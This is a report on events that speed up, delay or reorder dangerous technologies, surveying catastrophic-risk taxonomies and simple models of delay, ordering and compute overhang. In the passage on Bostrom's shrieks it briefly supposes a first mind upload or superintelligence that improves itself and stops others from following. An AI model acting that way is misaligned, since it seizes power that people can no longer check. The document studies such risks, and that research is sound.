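# Events that change the pace and order of technological development, and their place among global catastrophic risks

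## What these events are and how global risks are classified

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Familiar examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic and the impact of a large asteroid, but much of the literature concerns potentially dangerous technologies that do not exist yet. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the term has no single precise definition and that the thresholds in use differ widely. One is ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another is the death of a tenth of the world's population. The Second World War, which killed roughly three percent of the people then alive, easily meets the first threshold but not the second.

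An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors' descendants recovered and went on developing.

Some events affect both kinds of risk indirectly. They kill few people, or at least leave civilization standing, but they speed up, slow or reorder the development of powerful technologies, which makes a later catastrophe more or less likely. There is no established term for them, so this report calls them "timing events". The Second World War sped up the development of the atomic bomb, and accidents at nuclear power stations helped to slow the spread of nuclear power. COVID-19 changed the order in which technologies arrived, because money and urgency sped up work on new kinds of vaccine while laboratory closures delayed research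 in other fields.

The idea of a timing event appears in the literature under several names, usually as a minor part of a classification built for another purpose. Its place in each classification depends on the criterion used to sort the risks.

### Sorting by how the disaster ends

Most later schemes build on or dispute the one in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, and it can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable or terminal. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but its victims can recover or cope, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

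Nearly every timing event falls outside that box. A reactor accident is local and, for most people, endurable. The grid classes deep recessions, moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons as global and endurable. Bostrom lists both world wars and Chernobyl among the disasters from which humanity has learned by trial and error, and he calls even the worst of these "mere ripples" that did not determine the long-term fate of the species. He dates the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he considers the nuclear arsenals that followed a much greater one. The grid does not connect the war to the bomb. The war looks much less like a ripple when one considers the counterfactual, meaning how the technology would have developed without the war.

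Bostrom divides existential risks into four types, named after lines of T. S. Eliot. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater capacities and longer lives than ours. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity, but only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually loses the things we value.

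These categories sort risks by how they end, and timing matters more in some than in others. Crunches include "technological arrest", where further progress proves too difficult, and a stable world government that permanently stops progress. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but added that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to reconsider them. One of his shrieks depends entirely on which of two technologies comes first. If engineers learn to copy a human mind into a computer before anyone builds human-level artificial intelligence, the first such copy might improve itself, surpass everyone else and stop others from following.

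Bostrom also considers whether delay alone could be a disaster. If a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition would be a shriek if it were not completed until eighty years after he wrote, because almost all of them would be dead by then, barring a breakthrough in extending life. Bostrom does not settle whether a good future must meet that condition. In his scheme, then, a delay counts as an existential disaster if it is permanent, or if one takes a particular view about whose survival matters. An ordinary delay of ten or twenty years, the kind a war or an accident can cause, does not fit any of his categories.

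His method does use the order in which technologies arrive to estimate the probability of a disaster, though that order is not itself a kind of disaster. To estimate humanity's chances directly, he says, one would want to know such things as how likely superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) is to come before advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom).

### Changing the order on purpose

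In the same paper, Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones so that protection comes first. He reasons that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, nobody can enforce a complete ban on it in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence the rate at which technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while putting off biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many powers can attack.

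Bostrom then applied the rule to superintelligence and concluded that it was better to develop it early. He argued that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanomachines and a working defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The argument depends on the difference between what later writers call a step risk, incurred once in passing through a transition, and a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. It also depends on the superintelligence being safe enough to help, and Bostrom's own list of bangs includes "badly programmed superintelligence". A reader who thinks extra years would make the transition to superintelligence much safer can accept Bostrom's rule and still conclude that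 nanotechnology should come first.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, made one of the earliest attempts to steer technology for social benefit. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they developed and spread defensive warfare techniques to make aggression impractical.

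This kind of steering requires some idea of what leads to what. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a "tech tree", a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. No such map exists, which also makes timing events harder to judge. To say that an event brought a dangerous technology closer, one has to know roughly what obstacles to developing it remained before the event.

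A timing event can accidentally produce the effect the strategy aims for, or the opposite effect. Deliberate policy also produces timing events. For example, a moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to a line of research or deployment, usually meant to be temporary. If laboratories obey it, it changes when a technology arrives. The effect may be smaller than intended, because a halt can leave an overhang of unused inputs, such as computing power, that build up during the halt and allow a sudden advance when it ends.

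### Things that change the odds

Bostrom's types leave no obvious room for something that is not itself an existential disaster but makes one more likely. Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on extinction risk, ran into this difficulty too. *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) is a book on the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. Some years later, Turchin drew a map of about a hundred of these risks, hoping that it would work like a periodic table, with gaps that would help to predict new ones. He sorted the risks by their basic mechanism and by the historical epoch in which each could happen, and he assumed that exponential technological growth would lead to extremely powerful technologies by the middle of the century.

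A reader objected that the map mixed different kinds of things. The reader argued that resource depletion might bring down a civilization but could hardly kill everyone, and that fascism was bad but not an extinction risk. The reader also said that one entry seemed like a desirable future and that voluntary extinction was missing. Turchin replied that the map was meant to show only extinction risks, but that the collapse of civilization and dangerous belief systems raise the probability of extinction. He proposed putting all such factors on a separate line at the bottom, labeled "second level risks".

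The reply concedes the complaint and improves the map. It also shows that the bottom line of Turchin's map would have to cover very different things. A fanatical ideology, a famine and a breakthrough in gene synthesis all change the probability of extinction, but in quite different ways. Timing events would be one group of entries on that line. The word "risks" would suit some of them badly, since an event that speeds up or delays a technology can lower the probability of extinction as well as raise it.

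In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined the idea more clearly. A risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself, and a security factor lowers that probability. The usage follows public health, where smoking is a risk factor for many diseases without being one of them. Ord's leading example is war between great powers, which could raise the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI at once.

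He also proposed a way to measure one. Write X for existential catastrophe and f for the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is the total risk at its present level minus the total risk at its minimum:

Pr(X | f = present level) − Pr(X | f = minimum)

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, or about 16.7 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that guaranteed peace between the great powers would lower it to 15 percent. Great-power war would then account for 1.7 percentage points. This measure covers every way a factor affects the risk, without anyone having to list them. But both numbers are judgments, and the error in either could easily be larger than the difference between them.

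This measure needs some adjustment to fit timing events. International tension has a level that can rise or fall, and one can at least imagine its minimum. A particular war or reactor accident has either happened or not, so the natural comparison for a past event is between the world with it and the counterfactual world without it. The difference in risk can be negative. An accident that held back a dangerous technology would be a security factor, however awful it was for the people near it, and an event that advanced two technologies together might be a risk factor through one and a security factor through the other. Ord's total for a century also does not show the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate matters a great deal for timing because two histories can have the same total risk but face the danger in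 different decades.

### Taking a catastrophe apart

*An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) reprints two schemes that classify disasters by how they happen rather than by how they end. One of them, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), splits each scenario into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and a human failure to prevent or mitigate it. In the paper's example, an asteroid impact throws up dust, winds spread the dust, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply. The human failure is that nobody had the means to deflect the asteroid.

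The critical systems range from physical conditions such as sunlight, through cells and bodies, to ecosystems and the technical systems that deliver food and health care. Harm can spread through air and water, things that copy themselves (a virus, a computer worm) and human networks such as air travel. Classifying risks this way shows that different causes can affect the same systems or spread in the same way. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten to reduce sunlight, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against any of them.

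Timing events fit into this scheme mainly under failures. If the lack of a deflection system is a failure of mitigation, then an event that delayed the system by twenty years helps explain that failure. Timing events can also fit under mechanisms of spread, where Avin and colleagues include individuals' growing access to ideas, designs and manufacturing tools, such as those of do-it-yourself biology. An event that made dangerous designs public ten years early would belong there. But the scheme covers what would fail at a single point in time, taking the technology of the day as given.

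Their treatment of Fukushima, the 2011 Japanese nuclear accident, illustrates the limitation. They use it as a small disaster with lessons for large ones, above all that the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry were also charged with promoting it. That lesson is fair, but the three components don't cover how the accident affected the future of nuclear power in Japan and elsewhere.

The other scheme comes from three scholars who approach the subject from law and policy. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first presented their argument at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They think the field has fixed too much on single, spectacular causes of death, and they borrow a formula from disaster studies:

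Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the two. A strong earthquake is a hazard, buildings that cannot withstand it are a vulnerability, and putting them in an earthquake zone is exposure. The multiplication signs are best read as a reminder that all three matter, since there are no units for calculating the product.

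Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are inherent to being a living creature in this universe. Others arise from omission, negligence or intention, which they match to legal categories. Delayed protection belongs under omission. Their examples of omission are the missing defence against asteroids, which engineers could build with existing technology, and the lack of investment in foods that could sustain people through a volcanic winter. An event that delays such a technology prolongs an existing vulnerability. If an event instead brings a dangerous technology forward, it adds a hazard, possibly before anyone has prepared for it.

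They also argue that the hazard need not be large. If a system is fragile enough, a minor shock can set off a cascade, so a "boring" sequence of small failures may end as badly as an asteroid impact. In a related pattern, the double catastrophe, a first disaster removes a protection or capacity and so brings on a second, worse one. The evidence that small shocks can cause collapse comes largely from past civilizations, along with comparisons to sandcastles and houses of cards. Those cases make it plausible that a small shock can destroy a weakened society, but they are weaker evidence about a global society, which is more connected than ancient states were and also has far more resources.

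The same chapter comes close to describing a timing event in its discussion of AI. Liu and colleagues call trends such as unemployment through automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda a "meta-level existential threat" if they provoke rushed regulation or spoil international cooperation. These trends would not directly cause a catastrophe, but they would leave societies less able to deal with other dangers, including synthetic biology and climate change. Like timing events, they affect risk indirectly, but they do so through politics and need not change when any technology arrives.

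### Which events belong

An episode that harms nobody but acts on other risks seems better described as an "event" than as a risk. Around 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but the researchers published their work openly, and Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar alteration would make human smallpox deadlier. The episode barely registers on his grid because it had no human victims. Its importance, if it had any, was that it put dangerous knowledge into circulation earlier than would otherwise have happened.

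A worse problem is that the class could include almost everything, since recessions, patent laws, visa rules and the career choices of gifted chemists all affect technology. A timing event should therefore affect a technology that bears on catastrophic risk, and be distinct enough that we can date it and imagine it not happening. Requiring a distinct event excludes slow trends, such as the steady fall in the price of computing, which may well matter more than any single event. Liu and colleagues would reasonably object to this exclusion. But a trend with so many causes has no clear counterfactual, whereas one can at least argue about what physicists would have done in the 1940s without a war.

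An event can be both a catastrophe and a timing event. The Second World War was both, and so was COVID-19 under the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. The two effects should be assessed separately, because the deaths are a harm even if the event reduces later risk. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) allow that a smaller catastrophe may limit risk by stopping technological development. A general collapse of civilization is the extreme case. It is also an enormous delay if civilization recovers, but if recovery never comes, it is a crunch in Bostrom's sense and the question of timing no longer arises.

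As a working test, an event belongs in this category if it had a traceable effect on when, or in what order, a dangerous or protective technology arrived. An effect is traceable if one can name the technology and the route (money, people, law, knowledge) and give evidence about what would have happened without the event. "Arrived" has to be defined case by case, because the first working example of a technology and its spread to many users can be decades apart. The same technology can be both dangerous and protective. AI-assisted surveillance, an example from Liu and colleagues, might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents or expose nuclear forces that used to be safely hidden. The technology only has to matter to catastrophic risk for the event to qualify, and whether the event made things better or worse is a separate question.

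Under this test, the mousepox experiment counts as a timing event only if someone can show that its publication brought forward work on more dangerous viruses. A recession counts only if it demonstrably delayed or ended a relevant programme. The object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 released about a hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and flattened trees up to 40 kilometres away, but it seems to have neither sped up nor delayed any technology. If it had exploded over a capital city, it would have killed a great many people and might also have led to work on asteroid defence generations earlier, which would have made it a timing event.

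## How a change of pace or order changes the total risk

A war or an accident that speeds up or delays a technology by ten years may leave humanity safer, less safe or about where it was. Much depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a state risk, because the total chance of one grows for as long as nobody can deflect asteroids. The first test of an atomic bomb carried a step risk, if the worry about igniting the atmosphere was reasonable. Delaying the test by ten years would not have made that danger ten times as large, and might have reduced it if someone had used the time to check the calculations.

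### When delay helps

Suppose that the world faces a constant hazard rate λ until it makes some dangerous transition. The transition carries a step risk s(T) if it happens in year T, and getting through it ends the background hazard for good. Humanity survives T years of waiting with probability exp(−λT), which is close to 1 − λT when λT is small, and then survives the transition with probability 1 − s(T). Its overall chance is the product:

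Survival = exp(−λT) × (1 − s(T))

Another year of waiting makes the first factor slightly smaller and, if people use the year well, makes the second one larger. Differentiating with respect to T shows that delay raises the chance of survival when

−s′(T) > λ × (1 − s(T))

The left side is the yearly fall in the step risk. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and a step risk of 10 percent, the right side is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09 percentage points a year. Waiting a year would therefore be barely worthwhile if safety work cut the step risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent in that time, and not worthwhile if it cut the risk only to 9.95 percent.

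Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives this condition for the launch of a superintelligent system, then assumes that the launch becomes about a tenth less risky each year. On those numbers, the best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to about 1 percent, which would take 39 years if it started at 50 percent. But a government that feared nuclear attack and put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would maximize its own chance of survival by launching when the risk reached about 9 percent, after only 17 years. Binder infers that spreading a safety technique could therefore raise the total risk. A technique that cut the step risk from 15 percent to 8 percent, for example, might persuade such a government to launch about two decades too early for everyone else.

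Nobody has measured either of the rates in the condition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on controlling it would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. For the state risks, McAleese uses Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural causes, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These add up to about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year of research.

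Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, carry about 8 percent risk over the century on Ord's figures, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying superintelligence might be right if their total risk is larger than AI's, though one more year of delay might still help. But the condition above compares rates, and totals are a poor guide to those. Eight percent spread evenly over a century is a little under 0.09 percent a year, so on these numbers delay is clearly better, even though the two totals are similar. The guess of one point a year would have to be about twenty times too high to reverse this result. However, the risk may not be evenly spread. If a pathogen technology were about to arrive next year, waiting through that year would be more dangerous than the average suggests.

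The background hazard may not be low. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on part of Bostrom's book, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that if no civilization around some 10²² stars has spread far enough for us to notice, something may regularly stop civilizations from spreading. Runaway AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because it would itself spread visibly. The dangers that come before AI may therefore be larger than they look, and waiting may be riskier. But the obstacle could equally be in our past, for instance at the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible aliens is not evidence about λ.

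The hazard rate also depends on what one counts as a loss. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average and might gain 1,400 if a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Their background hazard is ordinary death, at around 2.5 percent a year. If the step risk is 10 percent, that risk must fall by roughly 2.2 points a year, instead of 0.09, to make waiting worthwhile. The best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays can make sense if one also counts future generations.

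All of this assumes that the transition ends the background hazard. Superintelligence might do that, but most technologies do not, and some make the world more dangerous to live in. If the hazard rate is λ₀ before the transition and λ₁ after it, then over any fixed period the condition becomes

−s′(T) > (λ₀ − λ₁) × (1 − s(T))

If nuclear weapons raised the hazard rate, then λ₁ is the larger number, the right side is negative, and delaying them would have reduced the total risk even if nobody had used the extra years to prepare. An event that brings such a technology forward by ten years adds ten years of exposure to it.

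Going through a transition slowly is different from starting it late. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the run-up to very capable AI as a period with both state risk and step risk. It adds up the hazard rate over time to get the cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). At full speed, the scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and half of the cumulative hazard is state risk. Going half as fast doubles the state part because people spend twice as long with each dangerous model. The step part stays the same because it depends on how far the technology moves. Without any gain in safety, the chance of catastrophe would therefore rise from 75 to 87.5 percent. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh this increase.

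### When order matters

Suppose technology A has a step risk of 10 percent and technology B has a step risk of 3 percent, but developing B first would help people handle A and cut A's risk to 4 percent. If B comes first, the probability of surviving both is 0.97 × 0.96, so the total risk is 6.9 percent. If A comes first, the total risk is 10 percent if A then removes all of B's risk, and 12.7 percent if A does nothing about B. Developing B first is therefore safer, even though it means facing two dangers when developing A first might mean facing only one.

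This advantage is easy to lose. If B cuts A's risk only to 8 percent, developing B first carries a total risk of 10.8 percent, which is higher than developing A first if A would have removed B's risk. For B first to be safer in that situation, B must cut A's risk below 7.2 percent. Waiting for B also prolongs any background hazard that A would end. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once it delays A by more than about 34 years, even in the favourable case.

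Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology has the same form, with superintelligence as A and nanotechnology as B. If superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology doesn't change the risk from superintelligence, the total risk is 10 percent if superintelligence comes first and 12.7 percent if nanotechnology does.

That comparison holds the step risks fixed, but they can depend on how the order comes about. McAleese points out that hurrying superintelligence so that it arrives first leaves less time to make it safe. If the rush raised its risk above 12.7 percent, developing it first would no longer lower the total risk. Slowing nanotechnology produces the same order without losing that time, which is why differential technological development is attractive. Two timing events can therefore lead to the same sequence of inventions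 but have opposite effects on the total risk.

It is also hard to speed up or delay one technology without affecting others. Bostrom calls it "technology coupling" when work on one technology tends to bring about another. His example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into a computer. Emulations might be a safer first step than AI designed from scratch, because they would start with human values and people would better understand their abilities. But research on copying brains might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing anyone's mind. Suppose that emulation is B in the example above, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 15 percent risk. Aiming for B then gives a lower total risk than having A first only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead is below about 38 percent.

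Emulation may also be followed by a second transition, to AI proper. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but finds it unclear whether it would lower the total risk once the second is included. The second might go more smoothly, since fast and numerous emulations would already be there to manage it.

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could steer technology this finely. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) quotes his view that useful and harmful techniques are too closely mixed for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. The example on order supports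 this, because a gap of a few years is enough if B arrives and people put it to use in that time.

### More people with dangerous tools

The hazard rate need not stay constant while the world waits. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, let it grow with the number of people who could cause a disaster. They begin with n groups, each of which has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year. After T years, the probability of at least one is

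1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

With 100 groups and a p of 0.00001, the risk reaches 10 percent after about a century and 95 percent after 3,000 years. They then suppose that equipment such as DNA synthesizers keeps getting cheaper, so the number of "agents" able to use it grows exponentially, from one to e^(0.5t) after t years. In their table, the accumulated risk rises from 1.4 percent at year 10 to 98.7 percent at year 20. They conclude that most of the danger falls within a "dangerous decade", which they think could begin as early as the 2020s.

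The table overstates the risk because it puts the growing number of agents into the original equation, which applies the final number to all the earlier years. At year 20 there are about 22,000 agents, and the table treats them all as active from the beginning, although there were fewer than 150 even at year 10. The draft's other formula avoids this error by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year. Adding up the hazard year by year gives a risk of about 43 percent at year 20.

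The growth rate is also wrong. Shovelain and Turchin want the number of agents to double every two years, as the number of components on a computer chip does under Moore's law, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years. If the number of agents doubled every two years, there would be only about 1,000 at year 20, and the accumulated risk would be 3.4 percent.

| Year | Risk in the draft's table | Summed year by year | Summed, with two-year doubling |
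|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 14 | 14% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 37% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| 18 | 76% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 43% | 3.4% |

These corrections delay the danger but don't remove it. With two-year doubling, the risk still reaches 43 percent by year 28 and 95 percent by year 33. The climb from 1.4 to 98.7 percent takes about 16 years instead of about a decade. Because growth is exponential, making every agent ten times less dangerous delays the draft's curve by only about five years.

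A more serious problem is that the model includes nothing to counter the growing risk, such as better defences or government reactions to near misses. In a second version, where the technology also becomes more dangerous, the risk goes from almost nothing to certainty in under three years. Shovelain and Turchin admit that this is too simple, since most groups would hesitate to start something almost sure to kill them. One of them later posted the draft online with a note saying that work on it had stopped in 2018 but that its central idea, faster-than-exponential growth of the accumulated risk, still held.

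The model can still illustrate the effect of a halt. Suppose a war or a treaty freezes the number of agents for ten years at year 14, after which growth resumes at the old rate. On the draft's numbers, the hazard rate at that point is about 1.1 percent a year, so the frozen decade adds about 0.11 to the cumulative hazard. At any given date after the halt begins, the world with the halt has accumulated less risk; by year 24 the figure is about 13 percent, against 98 percent without the halt. But by the time it reaches the technology that the other world had at year 20, it has run the same risks plus ten extra years at 1.1 percent a year.

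So the halt lowers the total risk only if something improves in the meantime. If the technology of year 20 would bring effective protection and end the danger, the safety work done during the halted decade would have to cut the remaining hazard by about a fifth to offset the delay. If protection instead comes from work that the halt doesn't affect, such as negotiating treaties or building up public health services, it arrives on the same date either way, and the halt greatly reduces the total risk. Much of the disagreement about delay is over whether safety improves with time or with technological progress.

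Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a smaller global catastrophe, one that stops technological progress without killing everyone, may limit the risk. They draw on Willard Wells, who wrote in 2009 about humanity's chances of survival, and credit him with the estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as probable as larger ones. If a smaller catastrophe usually comes first, it may stop the spread of dangerous tools before anyone can use them to cause extinction.

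Taken at face value, Wells's ratio means that the smaller disaster comes first in two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. If civilization recovers and repeats the process, the same odds apply, and after three rounds the chance of having met the larger disaster is between 58 and 70 percent, unless the survivors do something differently. The draft also assumes by definition that the smaller disaster stops progress. A real one might not, and the Second World War sped up a good deal of technology. Shovelain and Turchin add that if the number of agents grows very quickly, many small disasters may strike at once and amount to a large one.

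### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists have reached almost the opposite conclusion about speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate δ that depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, the time spent around each level is proportional to 1/Ȧ, and the cumulative hazard over all future time is

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

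Faster development means less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the hazard rate summed over all time is finite, speeding up lowers that sum. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration does not worsen the long-run odds. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate never falls to zero and a catastrophe eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life may well have been safer then, but people would have to repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in disaster.

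Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, which is a serious limitation for timing events. In their counterexample, safety measures improve over time regardless of the pace of technology, and the hazard rate is the technology level divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and that chance is zero. Wars and accidents usually speed up or slow down only some technologies, so they are more like the counterexample than the case the theorem covers.

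The model so far gives no reason to expect the danger to ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. They set it at 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

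In one simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is roughly 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. An extra step risk of little more than 1 percent would cancel the gain.

A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of this line of work, objects that if the risk curve peaks high enough, it may be better to stop growing than to pass through the peak. In the model, stagnation is eventually fatal, but that can take a long time. At 0.1 percent a year, a frozen world would take about 430 years to accumulate the same 35 percent risk that the growing world faces over its whole future. Preferring growth therefore means caring a great deal about what happens centuries from now and doubting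 that a frozen world could use that time to make itself safer.

Readers of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised a related objection, that a halt would also lower the hazard rate because people would stop inventing new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deal with this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, ten risky experiments carry the same total risk whether they take place in one year or in ten. Crowding them together raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

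Good policy can make faster development safer even when ζ is above 1, because one safety measure may cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses, for example, covers every laboratory, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restate the conclusion, saying that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the strong policy results in the 2024 paper assume a planner who spends the right amount on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that real governments may fall far short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that without this assumption, if nobody uses the wealth from very capable AI to reduce its dangers, faster growth raises the extinction hazard. Even a slightly cautious planner then accepts very little of that danger, however fast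 the growth.

Clancy studies whether a funder should pay to speed up science. In his model, synthetic biology at some point causes a jump in the yearly risk of man-made pandemics, and faster science makes both that jump and the benefits of science arrive sooner. In his preferred estimate, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilization is not at risk, the new dangers would have to kill more than about an additional 0.15 percent of the population each year (12 million people in a world of eight billion) to outweigh the benefits.

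The forecasts Clancy uses are well below that level. They come from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks, about half specialists and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the specialists gave just over 10 percent.

Including extinction risk changes the result. The specialists' figures imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' figures do. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures imply that anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures, but his opening example is an unbalanced acceleration, in which a philanthropist speeds up academic biology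 and so brings bioweapons forward. The AI that might have defended against them develops elsewhere at its old pace.

### Overhang as an objection to delay

A delay may also not last, because an overhang built up during a halt can let the technology jump forward afterwards. For computer hardware, McAleese worries mainly that cheap, plentiful computing would let small teams build systems that only large companies can afford today. Small teams are less visible to regulators and less able to pay for safety staff. *Superintelligence 27* adds that developers with plenty of hardware could succeed by brute force, without understanding much about what they had built, and that everyone else would have less time to react.

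*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a model that can be used to calculate the size of the effect. In the model, an AI company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything. If a halt postpones the start by 12 months and the company then devotes its usual share of computing to research, Gan's equations imply that it covers the same distance in about 11 months and finishes only five months late. More than half of the delay disappears, and the company goes through the most dangerous stretch much faster.

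Whether the faster stretch is worse depends on ζ. If each advance carries a fixed risk, a jump does not add to the step risk, and it reduces the time spent with each dangerous model. A jump does harm by removing opportunities to notice a problem and fix it before the next advance.

One reply is to spend the surplus computing power on safety. After a year's wait, the company in Gan's scenario has four times the computing power, so it could follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing instead of half. Gan therefore proposes doing safety research first, then developing the technology at the original speed with all the spare computing devoted to safety. In the scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Those figures depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The plan also needs a regulator who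 can hold the company to the slower path when a faster one is available.

Another reply is to restrain the input as well. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress, but admits that chip manufacturers have strong reasons to resist. Some restraint may happen anyway, since a company that expects fewer customers for its chips has less reason to build factories. Many inputs also deteriorate during a long halt, as teams break up and people forget skills that nobody wrote down. An overhang is most plausible where the input is cheap to store and has other buyers who keep paying for its improvement, as with general-purpose computing or DNA sequencing.

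### Whether events matter at all

A broader objection is that technology follows its own course, which events hardly change. Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) trace this belief back at least to the historian Henry Adams. Early in the twentieth century, Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that we could be surer of a technological "singularity" than of the processes that would lead to it.

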